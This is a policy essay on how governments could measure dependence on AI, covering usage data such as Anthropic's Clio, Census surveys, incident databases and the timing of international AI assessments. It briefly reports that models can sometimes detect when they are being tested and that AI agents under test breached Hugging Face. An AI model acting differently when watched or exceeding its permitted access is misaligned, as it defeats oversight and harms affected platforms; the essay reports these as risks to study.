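Norway already has a national registry of colonoscopy quality, which Pedersen and colleagues used for their trial. If such a registry recorded whether the AI was on, and clinics switched it off on randomly chosen days, they could produce the yearly figure with little extra paperwork.

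Most professions have no such registry, but testing their members would usually be safer. Accountants can work on invented tax returns, and nurses can assess written cases. Testing 1,000 people in each of ten professions for half a day each year would take 5,000 working days, about as much as 23 full-time staff work in a year, plus the time needed to write and mark the tests. The results would look too good, because people try harder in a test than in ordinary work, and those who doubt their skills may decline to take part.

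The tasks would also become less useful as jobs changed and answers leaked. The monitor could replace a few each year and keep the rest, so that each test overlapped with the last.

Employers could gather more evidence on automation bias by running what Bengio and colleagues call reliance drills, which check whether staff trust AI too much, for example by planting mistakes in its advice. If many hospitals ran the same drill, a monitor could combine their results. Some employers and staff would object to giving up AI's benefits even for a day, and people often rely on AI because it is convenient.

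A yearly test becomes harder to start the longer a country waits. The Polish researchers could study colonoscopy without AI because it was still routine care. Once AI is standard, switching it off looks like withholding treatment, and it is too late to measure how well doctors worked before they had it.

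## Getting data between reports

Governments can get new figures on AI between annual reports. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes the share of businesses that use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish summaries of what people do with their chatbots. But nearly all of these figures measure how much people use AI rather than how they would manage without it.

This limits both international assessments, which can report only what someone else has already measured and published.

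### What the UN Panel wants measured

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three ways to monitor AI systems after release: anonymised aggregate data on how people use them, incident reports, and outcomes that users report. It offers these partly because testing is unreliable, since models can sometimes detect a test.

AI developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. There is also no comparable total across providers. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT is approaching a billion weekly users, and several competitors report hundreds of millions, but adding these numbers would double-count people who use ChatGPT at home and Copilot at work. This overlap matters for monitoring dependence because someone who already uses two chatbots has a backup.

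Usage figures can also miss the use of downloaded models. If a hospital moved from an online service to a downloaded model, the developer's figures would show falling use, though the hospital would need AI as much as before. But an outage at the developer would no longer affect the hospital.

The Panel expects AI's economic and social effects to remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give statisticians more access. It wants countries to be able to track productivity, jobs, wages, trade, firm performance and the distribution of gains, but it does not list dependence on AI. A statistical office that followed the advice could learn how much AI had raised hospitals' output without learning how much of that output hospitals could maintain during an AI outage.

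### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study what people ask Claude without employees reading their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a nurse gives Claude notes on six waiting patients, including their names, and asks whom to see first.

1. An AI model reads the chat and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. The nurse's chat might become "rank emergency patients by urgency".
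2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups. The nurse's request joins others about prioritising patients.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes any group whose summary still reveals private information.
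4. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy. "Prioritising patients" might sit under "healthcare".
5. Analysts browse the result on an interactive map, where they can see how large each group is.

In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a monitor could afford to do it weekly. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, disputes how well the protection works.

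The privacy rules can also remove the data a monitor of dependence most needs. Clio treats information that identifies a small organisation as private, and it drops groups of conversations below a minimum size. If a country had only a few dozen ambulance dispatch centres and they all relied on Claude, their conversations could fall below that minimum and be left out of the totals, while millions of requests for recipes were counted. The 2024 study also excluded business customers.

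### What the developers publish

Anthropic uses this technology for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (2026), added measures of skill, task complexity, AI autonomy, success and purpose. The March edition, *Learning curves* (2026), covered about one week in February.

In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced these one-week samples with continuous daily sampling, which made short peaks visible. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A yearly average would hide this peak, even though an outage that day would have done far more harm to people filing their taxes than the same outage a month later.

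The June edition also measured how much people delegate. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, took one human instruction. The usage data can't show whether someone who hands over a whole article is unable to write one or is just saving time.

Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Most said they learned more with AI, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The respondents were also far from typical. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The main results don't cover whether respondents could switch to another AI or do the work without one.

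Frequent sampling doesn't guarantee frequent publication. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's online dashboard for the Index still gave 26 June as its last update.

Outside researchers have begun to use the data to answer their own questions. In August, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. A Stanford University group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied. This comes closer to measuring dependence than a count of users does, but it mainly shows what could go wrong if Claude gave bad advice, not whether people have alternatives. For example, a person who asks Claude about a contract may still be able to call a lawyer.

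METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, is having Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without it, and comparing those estimates to how long the tasks took with its help. If the estimates are accurate, they could show how much less work programmers would finish during an outage. Early results suggest that newer models save more time, so losing them would slow programmers down more.

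The pilot was slow and expensive. Clio's results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and nobody could check the answers by reading the conversations. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is more up to date. The October release covers a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, region, age group and whether they concern work. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse the data. OpenAI intends Signals to complement official statistics, but this dataset excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It could therefore include a nurse's personal ChatGPT account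 but not a hospital's official one. OpenAI publishes separate data on organisations.

The two companies' figures are hard to combine because Anthropic mostly counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages. Suppose half of all conversations are recipe requests of one message each, and the other half are requests for help with letters that take nine messages each. Recipes would make up 50% of conversations but only 10% of messages. A common standard would have to cover details like this before anyone could add up use across companies.

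### Asking businesses and workers

The most regular figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that the survey goes to 200,000 of its 1.2 million businesses every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The main AI question is whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks.

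*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6% of businesses used AI in the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. The share in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the average over six recent rounds was 40.7%.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put overall AI use between 17% and 20% from December to early May. More than half of the rise since November therefore came after early May, so an assessment published on 1 July could not have covered much of it.

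The series has one large break, in November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A hospital that used AI only for billing might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that measured use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, then jumped to about 18% under the new wording. A monitor that has to change a question can ask half its sample the old version and the other half the new one for a few rounds, so that analysts can join the two series.

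Politics could cause another break. Willison reports that the Bureau has run into trouble with a September 2026 executive order on the term "Super Intelligence". If that term replaced "AI" in the questionnaire, a dentist who uses a chatbot for billing might stop answering yes.

Counting every business equally understates the share of people who work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The paper drew on detailed questions about business functions and workers' tasks, which could help show what would stop in an AI outage. But those questions were a supplement that ran only from 17 November to 8 February, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

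Other surveys give very different results. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of 18% with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. A survey of individuals can pick up use that managers don't know about, such as a billing clerk pasting letters into a personal chatbot account. But it can miss AI built into the clerk's everyday software if the clerk doesn't know it is there.

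*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. This may differ from the Census figure because the surveys covered different countries, firms or respondents, or used different questions. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, so many of them could probably give it up without much trouble. Counting who uses AI doesn't distinguish these executives from a hospital that can't admit patients without it.

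The UN Panel also warns of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do or how much they use it. Companies have less reason to exaggerate in an anonymous official survey than in a press release, but a manager who has told investors that the firm runs on AI may still overstate its use of AI in the survey.

### Counting incidents and revenue

Incident databases record harm rather than use. The Panel points to databases kept by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD finds incidents in news coverage, while MIT classifies reported incidents by type of risk. Both can add cases between annual assessments, but a rising count may mean only that journalists have become more interested in AI.

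Most incidents involve harm done by an AI while it was running, so a hospital could go ten years without an incident and still be unable to work without its AI. A good safety record may even increase dependence, because few hospitals will pay to maintain an old method when the new one never fails. Ookla's count of user complaints is more relevant to dependence because it includes outages.

The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that a hospital got through with staff overtime might therefore never be reported. When an outage is reported, authorities could learn about dependence as well as safety by asking how long the service was down and what staff did instead.

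Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the AI industry's money and computing power. The Panel reproduces its figures for five AI companies, whose combined annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a year) rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to $73 billion in 2026. Anthropic accounted for $47 billion of the 2026 total, OpenAI for $25 billion, and xAI, Mistral and Z.ai together for about $1 billion. Because the total leaves out Google, the figures overstate how much customers depend on Anthropic and OpenAI.

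Revenue also depends on both price and quantity. If a developer halves its price and customers use twice as much, its revenue doesn't change, though those customers may have become much more dependent. A model that a hospital downloads for free adds nothing to the total.

Epoch AI's investment figures measure dependence even less directly. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle rose from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to an annual rate of about $650 billion in early 2026. This spending mostly reflects how much AI those companies expect to sell, and their customers may turn out to need less.

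### Equal use, unequal dependence

To infer dependence from use, a monitor needs information on how critical the task is, how long it would take to switch to another AI, and whether there is a fallback in the meantime.

Suppose two mail-order pharmacies, Ash and Birch, each send 10,000 requests a day to the same AI model and pay the same amount. Ash uses it to answer emails about deliveries. Birch uses it to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations before shipping them. The model then fails for five days.

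Ash's staff can answer 4,000 emails a day themselves, and Ash needs one day to switch to another model, so 6,000 replies go out late. Birch's pharmacists can check only 2,000 prescriptions a day, and Birch needs ten days to test a new model before trusting it with patients' safety. The old model comes back before the new one is ready, and by then 40,000 prescriptions are late.

Delayed work equals r × (1 − f) × the smaller of d and s, where r is the number of requests a day, f is the share the fallback can handle, d is the length of the outage in days and s is the number of days needed to switch. The last column of the table shows Birch after it has trained more pharmacists and tested a second model in advance.

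| | Ash | Birch | Birch after preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Task | Delivery emails | Prescription checks | Prescription checks |
| Share the fallback can handle | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Days needed to switch | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Delayed by a five-day outage | 6,000 emails | 40,000 prescriptions | 2,000 prescriptions |

The formula leaves out how critical the task is, so someone has to judge that separately. A late email is a nuisance, but a late prescription can put a patient in hospital, so Birch's 2,000 delays may still matter more than Ash's 6,000.

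The Census survey would count both pharmacies simply as users of AI. They would contribute equally to the developer's revenue, and a usage report could at best show that they used the model for different things. Birch's preparations cut its delays by 95% without changing its use of AI, so none of these figures would show the improvement.

### Adding the missing questions

Adding questions to an existing survey is probably the cheapest remedy. The Census Bureau could ask businesses that use AI which activity would stop first if their main AI service failed, how many days they would need to replace it, and how much of the work they could do in the meantime. If one in ten of the 200,000 businesses answered and a quarter of those used AI, each round would yield about 5,000 answers. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a national percentage would be about 1.4 percentage points.

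The answers would be less accurate than that suggests, because businesses that reply may differ from those that don't, many managers have never tried to switch, and some don't know that the software they bought contains AI. The Bureau could check the answers from a small sample of firms by asking them to run an activity without AI for a day. The UN Panel could then report the results every year without doing original research.

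Developers could help answer the question about fallbacks by publishing hourly usage data. Anthropic's new data is already hourly. If OpenAI published hourly totals too, a monitor could check whether ChatGPT's traffic jumped when Claude failed and estimate how many people had switched. This would work better for people using chatbots than for hospitals whose software connects to one model, and it would fail when both services were down.

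The table compares the existing sources on the three questions.

| Source | Latest figure or period | How often | How critical is the task? | How long would a switch take? | Is there a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index | June 2026 edition | Three editions in the first half of 2026 | Partly: purpose and type of output; a separate pilot judged the stakes | No | No |
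| OpenAI's Signals for individual users | Messages up to September 2026 | Regular updates | Partly: topic, and whether it is for work | No | No |
| U.S. Census Bureau survey | 24.6% of businesses, September–October 2026 | Every two weeks | Partly: business functions, in a temporary supplement | No | No |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, November 2025 | Several rounds a year | No | No | No |
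| Executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms, published in 2026 | No fixed schedule | No | No | No |
| OECD and MIT incident databases | No single headline figure | As reports come in | Only where an incident reveals it | Rarely | Rarely |
| EU serious-incident reports | Still a future duty in the Panel's July 2026 report | After each serious incident | Partly: severity of the harm | Only if authorities ask | Only if authorities ask |
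| Epoch AI's revenue data | $73 billion a year for five companies, 2026 | As new company figures appear | No | No | No |

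## Publishing in time

The Safety Report and the UN Panel issued seven publications between May 2024 and September 2026, whereas major climate assessments come out several years apart. But the quickest publications were mostly about what AI can do and how developers try to keep it safe. Findings on dependence usually did not appear until a full report came out.

### The timeline

| Date | Publication | Time since the previous one in the series | Coverage of dependence on AI |
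|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety Report, interim edition | – | Concentration, single points of failure, jobs |
| 29 January 2025 | Safety Report, first full edition | 8 months | The same subjects in more detail |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | 8½ months | A few paragraphs on AI companions and jobs |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | 6 weeks | Outside its stated scope |
| 3 February 2026 | Safety Report, second full edition | 10 weeks | Jobs, human autonomy, a short passage on single points of failure |
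| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel, *Preliminary Report* | – | Concentration, jobs, a little on skills |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Panel, first thematic brief | 12 weeks | Not its subject |
| By May 2027 | UN Panel, next annual report | Up to 10 months after the *Preliminary Report* | Not yet known |

Both series are timed to diplomatic meetings. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came out for an AI summit in Seoul, and the first full edition for one in Paris. The second edition appeared shortly before a summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York. That meeting coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals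 a widening US-China divide*.

Publishing an assessment when ministers meet puts its findings in front of them, but this timing has little to do with when hospitals make decisions. A hospital that renews its software contract in March can't use a report published in May to decide whether to renew.

In its press release of 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the 2027 report its first comprehensive one. If the Panel started a series of measurements in that report, readers would have no second measurement to compare with the first until about 2028.

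The Safety Report's schedule is less clear. No Key Update appears to have been published in 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still puts the number at two, both from 2025. No date for a third full edition seems to be public either. The British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) only directs readers to another website for "updates and future reports". At the India summit, Bengio pledged continued support for such assessments, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

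A third edition of the Safety Report would come out around February 2027 if the yearly schedule continued. By early December 2026, the newest evidence in the second edition was a year old.

### What happened after the writers stopped

Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before it was published. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one of these tests, o3 performed at a level that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

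In a Chair's note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio asked people to read the risk assessments knowing that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them. He explained that these advances could matter for cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control. He also cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that the cost of such advances was falling. Readers still had to work out for themselves which of the report's conclusions to change.

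Even this limited repair was possible only because OpenAI had announced its results. If several hospitals had switched to the same model during those 55 days, or laid off their last billing clerks, nobody would have issued a press release for Bengio to respond to. The report would probably have missed such a change in dependence without anyone noticing.

### The Key Updates

The Safety Report's team created the Key Updates because one report a year was too slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explained in the foreword to the first update (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) that AI can change significantly within months, and sometimes within weeks. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) gives the same reason.

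*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, uses reasoning models as an example. These models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new when the first full edition came out, and their implications were uncertain. Nine months later, the paper described them as "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day. This seems to show growing dependence, but the first Key Update focused on what the models could do.

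In a short passage on AI companions, the Key Update warned of emotional dependence and overreliance. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues reported little effect on total employment but noted a possible decline among young workers in jobs that use AI heavily. That finding probably came from the first version of the ADP payroll study, published in August. If so, the Key Update brought it to governments within about two months, almost four months before the next full edition.

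The update's best evidence of reliance was about programmers. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day, and in 2024 AI wrote an estimated 30% of the Python functions (small units of code) that American contributors added to open-source projects. Neither figure shows how much work programmers could finish without the tools. The update did not discuss market concentration.

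The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* covered technical safeguards and risk management. It left discussion of society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to the next full edition, which was published ten weeks later and included a section on the subject.

One of its findings still useful for measuring dependence is that the best models anyone can download were less than a year behind the best models available only from their developers. A hospital that lost access to its usual model might therefore find a replacement about as good as last year's model, if the hospital had tested the replacement beforehand and had the computers to run it.

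The first update covered risks with significant new evidence. This is a sensible way to keep the report short, but it makes the report less likely to cover subjects that few people study. Dependence could grow for a year without anyone publishing a new paper on it, which would leave nothing to update. Bengio has said that AI's potential to create or preserve monopolies deserves more attention from the media and the public than it gets, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. A Key Update on concentration could have drawn more attention to the issue.

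The timing of the updates also limited their value. Nothing was published for eight and a half months, and then both updates and the second full edition came out in less than four months. Between the two full editions, the latest publication was on average just over three months old. The average would have been six months without the updates, and two months if the same two updates had been spread evenly over the year.

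The updates did not make the coverage of market concentration any more current. In June 2026, the latest figure for cloud computing in either international assessment was still the 67% from the January 2025 edition, whose text was finished almost 19 months earlier.

### How quickly the UN Panel responded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to update its findings throughout the year with thematic briefs on new developments. Its first brief is a test of how fast the panel can work.

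The brief was about a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places the breach between May and July 2026. The brief came out on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the breach ended, depending on when in July that was. Without the brief, governments would have waited for the next annual report, probably until the following spring.

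The Panel saved some time by releasing the brief before editing was complete. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel published an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. The gathering may have set the date, so one brief is not enough to tell whether the Panel could work faster or normally takes longer.

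At the same speed, a brief on an outage like the one on 3 September would come out between late October and late November. This would be too late to help hospitals during the outage, but it could still prompt them to check their backups before the next one. A gradual loss of skill is a harder case, because no single event would lead the Panel to start writing.

### How old the information gets

The age of the information in a report depends on the drafting lag, L, and the interval between reports, T. The drafting lag is the time between the newest evidence in the report and publication. That evidence is L months old on publication day and L + T months old just before the next report. If readers consult the report evenly over that period, the newest evidence is on average L + T/2 months old when they read it.

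Both full editions of the Safety Report had a drafting lag of about two months. With that lag and a yearly report, the information is 8 months old on average and 14 months old at worst. With a report every six months, it is 5 months old on average and 8 months old at worst.

The faster the subject changes, the more a delay in publishing matters. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*) in *a* months. The UN Panel estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Task length means how long a person would need to do the same work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which it rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That is at least a tripling in seven months, which means it doubled every 4.4 months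 or less.

The table compares this with the use of AI in American health care. According to the Census survey, the share of health care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in about eleven months. At that rate, the share would double about every 18 months.

| | Yearly report | Report every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the information | 8 months | 5 months |
| Greatest age | 14 months | 8 months |
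| Growth in task length at the average age | 2.2 to 4 times | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| Growth in task length at the greatest age | 4 to 11 times | 2.2 to 4 times |
| Growth in health-care use at the average age | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Growth in health-care use at the greatest age | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

Suppose a yearly report correctly describes agents that can handle one-hour tasks. By the time the next report appears, agents may be handling tasks of four to eleven hours. A minister who used the old report to decide which jobs a hospital could hand over to AI would be relying on badly outdated information.

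Shortening the drafting lag by a month makes the information a month newer on average, while shortening the interval between reports by a month makes it only half a month newer. Publishing twice as often doesn't halve the age of the information, because the drafting lag stays the same.

However, the lag allows time for much of what makes these reports trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues describe how outside specialists review early drafts, and then the Expert Advisory Panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups review a combined draft. A shorter lag would give them less time to find mistakes. A monitor could avoid this trade-off by having experts review its method once and then publishing each new figure as soon as it is ready.

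### Why a yearly reading may be enough

The case for faster reports rests mainly on how quickly AI's abilities change, but many kinds of dependence change more slowly. As the table shows, the health-care figure in a yearly report would be too low by a factor of 1.4 on average. A government that believed 18% of health-care businesses used AI when the real share was 25% would probably want the same policy if it knew the real figure.

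Market shares also do not need to be published immediately. The American share of notable AI models fell by 9.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, a large change for one year. Even at that pace, an eight-month-old figure would be off by only about six points. Readers would not need monthly figures to see that the United States was still ahead and that its lead was shrinking.

In the Polish study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell by six points within about three months of the AI's introduction, so an individual's skill may fade quickly. But clinics don't all adopt AI at once. If a tenth of a country's clinics adopted AI each year and their doctors all lost six points, the national average would fall by only 0.6 points a year.

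Measuring such a slow decline more often could be misleading. With 810 examinations a year and a detection rate of 28%, the margin of error is about 3 points. If the monitor divided the same examinations into twelve monthly samples, each would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The monthly figures would vary widely by chance, and journalists would probably report each change.

Research on skills also takes so long that the interval between reports makes little difference. The Polish data came from late 2021 and early 2022, the study appeared in August 2025, and the Safety Report cited it in February 2026, when the data were almost four years old. Publishing reports half-yearly instead of yearly would have brought that evidence to readers three months sooner on average. A yearly skills test with directly published results would shorten the delay by years.

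### How fast each form of dependence needs a reading

Suppose an assessment publishes a report every T months, and each report comes out L months after evidence collection ends. In the worst case, a change happens just after collection ends and goes unreported for L + T months. If a government has D months before the change becomes hard to undo or does serious harm, and needs R months to respond, T can't be longer than D − R − L.

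The times in this table are rough assumptions for illustration, with a drafting lag of two months.

| Change | Time before serious harm or until it is hard to undo (D) | Time needed to respond (R) | Longest interval that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses across a country lose the skill to triage without AI | 10 years | 3 years | 82 months |
| A few firms take over most of a market | 5 years | 2 years | 34 months |
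| A hospital's last billing clerks leave | 18 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| A backup supplier moves into the main supplier's data centre | 3 months, until the next serious outage | 1 month | None |
| A shared supplier fails | Hours | Minutes to hours | None |

For skills, the formula allows almost seven years between readings, but one reading can't show a trend. With small samples, a monitor might need six yearly readings to detect a loss of one point a year, so it should still test every year. Yearly figures are also enough for market shares, unless a merger or a large contract suddenly changes the market.

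A yearly report could come two months too late for the hospital that is losing its billing clerks. Half-yearly figures would be fast enough, and quarterly ones would leave some room for delay. Payroll companies already collect employment data every month, so these figures could be quick and fairly cheap to produce. The decline in young Americans' employment grew by about four percentage points in eleven months. Quarterly figures could track a change like that reasonably well if the sample were as large as ADP's.

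The two international bodies are less able to track shared suppliers than any other form of dependence. When a backup supplier moves into the main supplier's data centre, even weekly reports would come too late if each took two months to write. The monitor would have to learn of the move within days, for example through a rule that suppliers report such moves, and tell the affected customers immediately.

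Once a shared data centre has failed, any new assessment will come too late, so a hospital that depends on the centre has to rely on a map of dependencies drawn up beforehand.

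## Turning a finding into a warning that someone must answer

A finding published in time still protects people only if someone acts on it. In July 2026 the UN Panel reported that a few companies dominate most steps of the AI supply chain. Governments will be able to discuss that finding at UN meetings until at least late 2027, but no government or company has to reply to it.

### From publication to Geneva

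António Guterres launched the *Preliminary Report* in New York on 1 July and told governments not to wait. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he added that what happens next is "up to all of us", which left no one in particular responsible.

The finding on concentration did get attention. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns* (2026) called it the report's central worry. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, warned that AI can leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind. He called such realities "impossible to set aside", although the UN's procedures make it easy to do so.

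Five days later, the Panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for it on 6 and 7 July. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres drew three warnings from the report, about speed, power and truth. He cautioned that concentration of power becomes harder to reverse the longer the world waits. Loreto Bravo, a Chilean member of the Panel, explained that this concentration affects who can adopt and profit from AI, as well as who can build it.

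Guterres then set out four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Capacity came closest to addressing concentration. He wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, but a country could spend that money with the same dominant suppliers. McNeil (2026) points out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that data centres built by domestic firms may still rely on NVIDIA chips, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models.

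On two other subjects, Guterres did name who should respond. He called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can use before releasing it. He also asked every major AI company to disclose its carbon, water and land use. Companies don't have to comply with either request, but a journalist can at least ask them whether they have. He made no similar request about dependence, such as asking AI companies to disclose which data centres they share with rivals.

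### How concentration became a divide

The Dialogue's two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially children's) and the need for international cooperation. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* refers to "persistent divides" in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and calls for investment, partnerships and access to technology. None of the four points mentions suppliers, market concentration or dependence.

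Closing the divide between countries that have AI and countries that lack it can concentrate more control in a few firms. If 100 hospitals that had no AI all start using the same model, the divide between them and richer hospitals narrows, but they now share a single point of failure.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes that the summary also stresses the ability to develop, shape and govern AI, not just access to it. This comes closer to the subject, because that ability would make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers.

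People had also raised dependence before and during the meeting. Bryson (2026) argued in *Notes for UN Global Dialogue on AI* that the world needs a diversity of AI providers for resilience as well as innovation, and some side events discussed technical and data sovereignty. But the organisers had received 1,532 written submissions, so four short points were bound to leave out a great deal. Points of agreement also tend to exclude subjects that divide countries, and the countries that host the dominant suppliers have little reason to complain about them.

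Even a stronger summary would not have bound anyone. The United Nations describes the four points as the Co-Chairs' own observations, and says the Dialogue is deliberately not a negotiating forum so that every country can take part on an equal footing.

### What happens to the finding next

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the second Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027, with Co-Chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

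The new Co-Chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that sets the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue, tells them to take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but this clause doesn't specifically mention the Panel's reports. A finding left out of the summary could therefore be left out of the consultations too, unless the Panel, a government or an outside group raised it again.

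The common understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's eighty-second session. McNeil observes that the UN's advisory body had warned about concentration before governments adopted the Compact in 2024, but that the adopted text largely left the problem out.

No one in this process has decided how much concentration is too much. The Panel reports that one firm has 80% or more of some markets, but doesn't say whether 60% would be acceptable. Bryson recalls that authorities have historically recognised and dealt with monopolies even where one company had only 10% of a market. Few competition authorities today would call a 10% share dominant, so governments can't assume they would all choose similar thresholds.

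Governments could use the 2027 Dialogue to ask the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for a yearly figure on dependence, provided that the Panel could calculate it from existing research. The Panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

### For and against recommendations

In Geneva, Bengio said the report made no policy recommendations because that was the Dialogue's role. But the Dialogue cannot negotiate, so the Panel was leaving policy decisions to a meeting that could not make them. Speaking for himself, Bengio called the current path "seriously dangerous" and urged governments to wake up. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, told companies that the Panel's mandate did not allow it to tell them what to do.

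The main argument for this restraint is that governments can accept the same evidence while disagreeing about policy. Suppose three governments learn that their hospitals depend on one foreign cloud company. One might build its own data centre, another might sign a contract with an ally, and the third might decide the risk is too small to justify the expense. All three could accept the finding, but recommending data centres would give two of them a reason to attack the report.

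Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) makes a similar case from China, welcoming the report as a way for countries with little expertise to join discussions based on the same evidence. This is only weak evidence that rival powers will accept the Panel's findings, because a finding that most of the largest computing clusters are in the United States does China little harm. Restraint has not won over the United States either, since it voted against appointing the Panel's members before they had published anything.

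Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in an article for CFR that governments regard a scientific body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and understands their political circumstances. But its scientific credibility, he adds, depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to publish evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages that credibility, but governments may ignore the findings of a body completely cut off from them.

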